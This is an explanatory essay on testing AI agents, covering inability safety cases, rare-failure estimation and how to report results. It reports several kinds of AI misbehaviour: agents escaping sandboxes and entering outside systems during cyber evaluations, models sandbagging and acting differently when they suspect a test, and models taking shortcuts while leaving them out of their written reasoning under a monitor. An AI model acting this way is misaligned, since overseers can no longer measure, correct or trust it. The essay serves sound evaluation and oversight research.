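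In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) at Anthropic found that recent Claude models went beyond their bounds in a fifth to a third of cases in deliberately weakened test settings, and that simple measures, such as describing the rules to the model, cut this by up to 96%. A 96% cut would reduce a rate of 30% to 1.2%, but the chance of at least one breach in 100 independent runs would still be about 70%. Fixing the weakness itself would make the action impossible.

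### Knowing that it is a test

Some models may deliberately underperform, for example because they infer that a high score would lead to restrictions. Researchers call this sandbagging. When it happens, a low score is a poor guide to capability, and repeating the same test may produce the same misleading result.

Models can also change their behaviour in a test without aiming for a low score. METR (2026) calls it "evaluation awareness" when an AI system detects that it is being evaluated. OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which measure propensities.

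An analysis of Google's Gemini, *models may behave worse when eval aware*, examines runs in which the model clearly reasoned that its situation was contrived. It groups these runs by what the model thought the situation was and compares each group's rate of unethical actions with the model's overall rate. Gemini avoided unethical actions when it suspected a trap. It still took some when it thought it was in a safety evaluation, but fewer than usual. As the title suggests, other kinds of suspicion may make a model behave worse, perhaps because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

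A test can therefore give a propensity that is too low or too high. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the agent realises that it is being tested, *r*₁ the rate at which it breaks a rule in those runs, and *r*₀ the rate in the other runs. Then:

measured rate = *a* × *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *r*₀

Suppose the agent recognises the test in 80% of runs and breaks the rule in 2% of those, but in 20% of the others. The measured rate is 5.6%. In real use, if the agent rarely suspects a test, it will break the rule nearly 20% of the time. If it instead broke the rule in 40% of the runs where it recognises the test, the measured rate would be 36%, and the test would overstate how often the agent breaks the rule in real use.

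Evaluators might try to estimate *r*₀ by discarding every run in which the agent writes that it may be in a test. This works only if the agent always writes down its suspicions and the remaining runs are otherwise similar to the discarded ones. They may not be similar, because an agent is probably most suspicious of the scenarios with the most obvious temptations. Discarding those runs could leave mainly scenarios in which the agent had little reason to break the rule.

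The difficulty affects decisions about leading models. When METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work, it disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it had seen some minor misbehaviour that the tests had not caught. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

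An agent can also be wrong about whether its surroundings are real. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. We cannot tell from these incidents alone whether the models would have held back if they had known the systems were real. But even if an agent takes an action only because it thinks it is being tested, that is little reassurance, because it can think so when the systems are real.

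### Whether written reasoning shows what an agent noticed

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators can search that reasoning for mentions of the backup folder. If the agent writes "there is a backup folder, but I should not open other people's files", it has noticed the folder and given a reason for leaving it alone. If the reasoning never mentions the folder, the agent probably missed it, but this is less certain because models do not write down everything that affects what they do.

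Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether models' reasoning acknowledges hints about the answer included in the questions. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning acknowledged the hint only one time in four on average. The model had evidently noticed the hint in the other cases too, since it changed its answer to match.

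*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) found a much lower rate for the same model using a different test. Models were asked questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?", and sometimes argued plausibly for "yes" to both. The rate of these systematic contradictions reached 13% for one model but was only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. The two results are compatible because Conmy's figure counts one kind of contradiction among ordinary questions, while the hint experiment's figure covers only cases in which a hint had already changed the answer. The hint experiment is more relevant to an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent that doesn't mention something failed to notice it.

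Written reasoning is still useful. In OpenAI research from 2025 that Naru News also describes, a monitor given only a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating, and a monitor also given the reasoning caught 95%. But its usefulness depends on how the developer trained the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty meant for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

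According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during the training run, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning. If the first figure reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The penalized run was small and not part of any released model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

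These rates give a rough idea of how strongly an agent's silence about an action suggests that it missed the action. Suppose the agent noticed the backup folder in half of the runs where the folder appeared in a list and the agent left it alone. An agent that missed the folder never mentions it. For each experiment, the table shows the probability that a silent agent had noticed the folder, if agents mention what they notice at the rate found in that experiment.

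| Rate of mentioning taken from | Share of noticed folders that the agent mentions | Chance that a silent agent had noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hints | 25% | 43% |
| Google's run, end | 63.6% | 27% |
| Google's run, start | 88.8% | 10% |

At the lowest rate, silence about the folder hardly changes the initial estimate of 50%, but at the highest it is fairly strong evidence that the agent missed the folder. But all three rates come from models that used a hint or a shortcut, and models that decline an opportunity may mention it at a different rate. Evaluators who rely on silence should at least find out whether the developer ever penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning.

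A mention is much better evidence of noticing, but it does not always show why the agent did not take the action. In many of the planted-solution runs, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution and moved on without giving a reason. It might have decided not to use the file, or it might never have considered what the file was for.

When an agent gives a reason for not acting, evaluators can test it by changing the task. If the agent writes that it will not open the folder because the files belong to someone else, evaluators can rerun the task with a sentence permitting it to use those files. An agent that then restores the record was probably holding back for the reason it gave. Permission also draws attention to the folder, but that is less of a problem here because the agent had already noticed it. If the agent still leaves the folder closed, its stated reason was at best part of the explanation.

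## What a low score can and cannot show

Even after evaluators have ruled out refusals, rules and deliberate underperformance as explanations for a low score, they have to decide what the score shows. Developers often want to conclude that the system cannot do the harmful thing and is therefore safe to release. A few runs in which an agent never opened the backup folder give that conclusion little support. A well-designed set of tests can give it much more, but only together with several claims that no score can establish.

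### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Nuclear energy and aviation companies have long used them. *Safety Cases* (2024) adapts the method to AI and illustrates the possible arguments with reasons to believe a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant, in jail, or someone who doesn't steal, or a trusted head of security may vouch for the diamond's safety. In an inability argument, the AI system is like the infant, who could not take the diamond even if nobody guarded it.

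*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases for AI would rely on the system's inability to cause harm. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues observed that developers already relied on this argument, whether or not they said so. A developer who can show that a system is unable to cause harm does not also have to show that its safeguards work or that it behaves well.

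*Safety Cases* breaks the argument into claims about the tests and the people who design them:

- A red team, meaning people who look for ways to cause harm, has identified the strategies that users or the system could follow if nothing restricted them.
- The red team has designed safe "proxy tasks", and a system that fails these tasks could not carry out the strategies.
- The system fails the proxy tasks even after training on them.
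- That training reliably brings out what the system can do.
- The system will keep failing as it learns, or as people modify it, while it is in use.
- The red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and the system are.

A low test score directly supports only the claim that the system fails the proxy tasks. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) adds the premise that the tasks are realistic enough for the results to predict what the system does in use. If the test network has one backup in an oddly named folder, but real companies keep several in obvious places, an agent could fail the test and still succeed at a real company.

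The red team cannot list every strategy, for the same reason that nobody can list every use of a screwdriver. A more achievable standard is to be about as good at finding strategies as the likely attackers, since a strategy that nobody finds does no harm. But the red team must also match the system itself, which is hard with leading models. The agents that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range found ways in that its designers had not planted.

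Training on the proxy tasks can also hide an ability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* describes a hypothetical model that solves physics problems best by running simulations. If the training examples show only exact derivations, the model will simulate less often and may do worse than before. Similarly, examples of people repairing a damaged database directly might teach the lost-record agent not to look for backups.

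Because the supporting claims are uncertain, *Safety Cases* recommends showing a margin of safety, for instance by testing easier versions of each task. Two agents that both score zero without help can have very different margins. One that still cannot restore the record when given the folder's location and a finished command is far from doing it alone, while one that succeeds once someone mentions the folder has almost no margin.

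An argument that a system is incapable of serious harm can rest on refusal training rather than failed tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses such training to support an example claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Refusals cannot support that claim, because further training can remove them, as OpenAI showed with gpt-oss-120b. They can instead support an argument about the system's safeguards or its behaviour.

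Inability arguments also become harder to make as systems improve. *Safety Cases* predicted that any system able to automate half of cognitive work would have some of the dangerous capabilities. In cybersecurity, a developer can hardly make this argument for a model that compromised the institute's hardest range in every completed run. The argument is still useful for smaller models and for harmful tasks that leading models cannot yet do.

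### Who has to notice the route

Goemans and colleagues start their cyber safety case from "risk models" that each specify an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a person without technical expertise uses an AI system to find flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then has to show that the system cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker.

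Specifying the attacker matters because a person can point out options that the agent would miss. The agent from earlier that rarely tries the backup restores the record in 3.6% of unaided runs, but in 90% of runs if someone tells it to use the folder. For misuse by a person who knows where companies keep backups, 90% is the relevant figure, because what the environment allows the agent to do matters much more than what the agent notices by itself.

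Even a novice can ask the agent to try again or copy instructions from someone more skilled. If one user in a million discovers a prompt that works and publishes it, everyone else can use it. A low discovery rate therefore offers little protection against misuse once a method is public, unless the method depends on details of one particular network.

When the concern is an agent that acts without direction, it matters whether the agent notices an opportunity. An agent that overlooks a way to copy itself to another server will not use it, even if it could do so easily. The 3.6% figure is then the better starting point, because it includes cases where the agent failed to look.

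But an agent's inattention is an unreliable safeguard. In the experiments with planted solutions, a different prompt made gpt-oss-120b follow up on the file more often, and many newer models look for answers that nobody planted. A developer who relies on inattention would have to measure it again after every new model, prompt or tool. An agent that lacks the skill to write to a database may also gain it in the next version, but a new prompt is less likely to supply it.

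The two kinds of case overlap. A well-meaning employee might mention the folder while asking for something else, or the agent might learn about it from a manual or another agent. Testing the agent both with and without the folder's location covers these possibilities, so evaluators don't have to predict which will occur.

### Rare attempts at scale

Suppose an agent tries a harmful route in one run out of 10,000. A test of 200 runs has about a 98% chance of containing no attempts, since 0.9999^200 is about 0.98. If customers run the agent a million times, the expected number of attempts is 100.

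To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt, the evaluators would need about 30,000 runs. The UK AI Security Institute paid an average of roughly $10 per long cyber run, and at that price one task would cost $300,000. If the evaluators instead stop at 200 runs and see no attempt, they can say with 95% confidence that the agent makes an attempt in less than about 1.5% of runs, which could still mean up to 15,000 attempts in a million runs.

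How much harm an agent's attempts cause depends on how often they succeed. If 90% of attempts succeed, 100 attempts lead to about 90 successes, but if only one in a thousand succeeds, 100 attempts will probably lead to none. An evaluator who lacks the resources to measure how often the agent makes the attempt can still measure what happens when it does, by instructing it to try.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how repeating a request changes the chance of getting a harmful answer. They gave five small and medium-sized models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using the most probable words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, with random variation, it gave at least one harmful answer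 to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

A second model judged which answers were harmful, and repetition also gives a judge more chances to make mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers on average has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. Evaluators who look for very rare behaviour therefore need to read the flagged answers.

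Running the same task more times may not reveal an attempt. An overall rate of one attempt in 10,000 runs could mean that every run has the same tiny chance of one. It could also mean that 1% of customers have a setup in which the agent makes the attempt 1% of the time, and that it never does so for anyone else. In the second case, evaluators who repeat one ordinary task will never see an attempt. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so varying the task is probably a better use of a fixed budget than repeating it.

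### Forecasting what the test did not show

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate rare behaviour without waiting for it to occur. They start from the probability that each request in a test brings out the behaviour. Most of the risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. If the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the test gets larger, evaluators can extrapolate to far more requests than they could ever test.

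Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that the worst request in *n* typically reaches. The method assumes that, for large *n*, −log *Q*(*n*) falls as a power of *n*, so each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies it by the same factor. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. In base 10, −log *Q*(*n*) has then fallen from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds. Two more tenfold increases bring it to about 2.7 and then 1.8, which gives a forecast probability of about 1.7% for the worst request in 100,000.

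Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem may appear after release, but too rough to show that a risk is just under a limit. The method also assumes that requests after release resemble those in the test. Most of the experiments measured the probability of particular words or multiple-choice answers, whereas for an agent that works for hundreds of steps, evaluators would usually have to estimate each probability from many expensive runs.

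Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect answers from the altered version, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the altered version gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and those answers are on average 2,000 times less likely from the original, the estimate is 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or one in 10,000. They could estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 samples. Over a long agent run, the weights for all the steps multiply, which would probably make the estimate much noisier.

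The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only a model's answers, not access to its internals. It samples prompts, keeps those with the most severe results (the top tenth, for example), searches near them for prompts with worse results, and repeats. If three rounds each keep a tenth of the prompts and a fifth of the last group reaches the target, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000. Eshra and colleagues applied the method mainly to excessively long answers. The search can follow gradual increases in length, but it would have less to guide it towards an action such as opening a folder, which an agent either does or does not do. The prompts are also artificial, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

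An estimated rate does not show what the rare cases look like, which developers need to know to prevent them. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour. It collected a billion answers from a small model, so that it could measure the true frequency of simple behaviours such as swearing or switching languages. No method was both efficient and faithful. Prompting was efficient but produced unrepresentative examples. Training on real examples came closest, but evaluators first have to find those examples, which is the work they were trying to avoid.

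### How deployment differs from the test

All these estimates assume that deployment resembles the test except in scale. In real use, an agent may have different tools and permissions, and it will encounter people and other agents that the test left out.

Suppose the lost-record agent is deployed in a real office. An employee gives it an administrator's account, so it can open folders that the test account could not. It can also ask a colleague where the backups are, which was not possible in the test and might raise the discovery rate more than any improvement in the agent. But a real office has thousands of folders to search, and an administrator who may notice unusual activity and lock the account. The test score could therefore be too low or too high, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

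Stix and colleagues recommend examining a system's deployment context (its use and the environment it works in) separately from the resources and permissions it has been granted. They also warn that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more of both. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, a developer may argue that a system cannot do something because nobody gave it the tools, but this argument becomes less convincing as systems get better at obtaining tools themselves.

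*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* suggests that some capabilities may appear only when a system interacts with millions of people and other AI systems. *Safety Cases* gives the example of a system that cannot help develop a biological weapon at release but keeps learning in use, and picks up the missing steps from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. No test before release could directly measure a capability gained this way.

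Xun and colleagues mention agents that tried to hack government websites during ordinary data retrieval, a task that did not look like a test of harmful behaviour. An evaluator who tested those agents only on assigned hacking tasks would have measured their skill, but not how readily they used it when a simpler approach failed.

### The most a user could get, or what users will get

Evaluators disagree about how much help should count towards a system's capability. Some want to count whatever a determined user could bring out, others what is likely to happen in realistic use.

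The case for counting everything starts from the fact that other people will try after the developer does. Riegler and colleagues point out that an outsider may have better software, more computing power or better ideas about the model's strengths. People also keep improving scaffolds after a model's release. A developer that has published the model for download cannot withdraw it when someone finds a better method. A developer that overestimates a risk can relax its precautions later, but one that underestimates it may have no way to correct the mistake. On this view, what matters is the best result a determined attacker could get, and a success counts even if it took 300 attempts.

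The opposing argument is that evaluators can make almost any system look dangerous if they work hard enough and describe the result loosely. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for a behaviour can turn up examples too rare to occur in practice. Riegler and colleagues found that careless scoring can exaggerate harm even more. They ran 225 automated attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, and a judge model counted 40% as successful. A person who read the answers found no usable harmful instructions. Three other automated graders rated between 2% and 12% of the answers harmful, so the human result depends partly on a strict definition of harm, but all three rates are still far below 40%.

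Exaggeration can cause harm. In June 2026, a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic said the cause was a jailbreak that amounted to asking a model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after its researchers tested the safeguards. Riegler and colleagues argue that there was no shared way to measure what the jailbreak added. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale that scores a jailbreak zero if a public tool can achieve the same result in a reasonable time.

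Those who favour realistic use also object to treating every unanswered question as a hidden danger. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that many catastrophic scenarios need capabilities that no system has demonstrated, and that evidence for one step in a scenario does not support the whole scenario. Similarly, when an agent fails a test, the fact that it might have succeeded with more help does not show that it would have.

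A low score is evidence against a capability, but weak evidence if even a capable agent would rarely succeed in the test. If a capable agent would restore the record in only one run in 10,000, 50 failures should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether the tested agent could use the backup, and they are not evidence of a hidden ability either.

The right standard depends on the decision. A company about to release a model for anyone to download should count what a well-resourced attacker could get the model to do, because the company cannot reverse the release. A hospital choosing an agent for its records, with fixed tools and someone watching, learns more from realistic use. Reporting how much effort a success took would help both. Readers told that a model "succeeded once in 300 attempts, after an expert had spent two weeks on the scaffold" can judge whether the attacker they have in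 mind could do the same.

Goemans and colleagues propose that limited elicitation may be enough to assess what an unskilled attacker could do. To assess a sophisticated attacker, evaluators need to use state-of-the-art methods, including further training, and continue until more work brings little improvement. Even then, a government might have private data on software flaws that the evaluators lack. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest setting the danger threshold low enough that a modest real-world improvement on the evaluators' results would not be harmful.

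### Safety frameworks and official rules

Many developers' safety frameworks require precautions once a model reaches a capability threshold. Under a standard Anthropic adopted in 2023, for example, the company must take specific measures to protect a model's weights if the model can survive and replicate on the internet. A low score on a test of this ability means the precaution does not yet apply, so whether the company has to act can depend on how much elicitation went into the test.

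*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) describes the three-part classification in the EU's Code of Practice, which covers capabilities, propensities and affordances. Affordances here are the ways a model's deployment and uses can enable or encourage certain outcomes. In the paper's example, a conversational interface may make it easy for people to produce deceptive content, even if nobody designed the model for that.

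This use of "affordances" keeps Gibson's idea that what is possible depends on both an actor and its surroundings, but the roles are different. In the example from Prandi and colleagues, the deployed model makes actions possible for its users, whereas the network does this for the agent in the lost-record task. The word also means something different here from Apollo's term for an AI system's resources. A company that lists only its agent's tools under "affordances" would therefore leave out part of what Prandi and colleagues describe.

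Prandi and colleagues also checked how well common benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities in the Code. They used a model to classify 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, most of them tests of general knowledge and reasoning. No question tested evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. Thirty-one questions covered offensive hacking, and 17 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

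The classification had errors, such as counting thousands of text-only questions as tests of handling images and other media. The study also left out purpose-built tests of dangerous capabilities, so it does not show that nobody tests for self-replication. It does show that a model's results on widely reported benchmarks, good or bad, provide almost no evidence about these risks. A missing test is easy to mistake for a reassuring result, because neither reveals a dangerous capability.

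The EU has begun enforcing its rules, but they were not written with scaffolds in mind. According to Riegler and colleagues, European Commission guidance gives someone who modifies a general-purpose model the duties of its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation. Building a scaffold uses no training computation, so it falls below that threshold. Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever controls a system should have to assess it, including the people who build the scaffold. In the United States, according to Stix and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should identify and report.

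### What a useful report contains

Riegler and colleagues propose that developers publish capability scores as lower bounds, together with the elicitation conditions, because a better method might reveal more capability. They also want independent evaluators to have the resources for elicitation that the developer cannot do.

Treating a score as a lower bound is a sensible default if the successes are real and the evaluators allow for chance. Two successes in 50 runs give a score of 4%, but at 95% confidence they show only that the success rate is at least about 0.7%. If an agent never succeeds, the lower bound is zero, which holds for every agent. A report of a zero score therefore also needs an upper bound, which applies only under the test's conditions.

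Published papers often omit those conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor audited academic evaluations of language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave the date of the evaluation, although the available models change every few months. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Their audit did not cover developers' reports on dangerous capabilities. An undisclosed setting does not make a result wrong, but a reader who doesn't know which model failed, or whether its reasoning was switched on, cannot tell what the failure rules out. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for authors and want journals and funders to require the disclosures.

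Some evaluators already report the steps towards harm separately. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks and profiles each model's hazardous knowledge, its resistance to persistent attempts to get around its refusals, how often it fails to comply with harmful requests, and how usable its answers are when it does comply. It does not combine these measures into one score because their units differ. A single score would have hidden that models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and that the more resistant models did not give less usable answers once they complied.

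A report on an agent test could treat discovery, attempts and success in the same way. The table gives invented results for a version of the lost-record agent that never succeeds without help.

| | No help | Prompt shows the folder's name | Prompt says to restore the record from the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs** | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| **Agent came across the folder** | 80 of 100 | Supplied | Supplied |
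| **Agent then tried the backup** | 0 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| **Attempts that restored the record** | No attempts | 1 of 1 | 18 of 20 |
| **Runs that restored the record** | 0 of 100 | 1 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The evaluators could say with 95% confidence, from the unaided runs alone, that this agent restores the record in less than 3% of runs under these conditions. They could not conclude that it is unable to use the backup, and the instructed runs show that it usually can. If their concern is a criminal who knows where to look, they should use the 90% success rate from the instructed runs. If their concern is an agent acting alone, the 3% limit is more relevant, but it still allows up to 30,000 successes in a million similar runs.

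The 80 unaided runs in which the agent came across the folder and left it alone need a closer look. The report should say in how many of them the agent mentioned the folder, what reasons it gave, and whether its developer had ever penalised it for what it wrote in its reasoning. It should also list any other routes the agent tried, since the table covers only the one the evaluators knew about.

The report should list the test conditions next to the table, including the model's version, the scaffold, the exact prompts, the agent's tools and permissions, the limits on time and tokens, and whether safeguards were active. It should also state which changes would make the results out of date. A new model or scaffold would require repeating all the runs. If the only change is that the company gives the agent a tool that searches the file server, the 18 successes in the instructed runs probably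 still stand, but the 0 of 100 does not.
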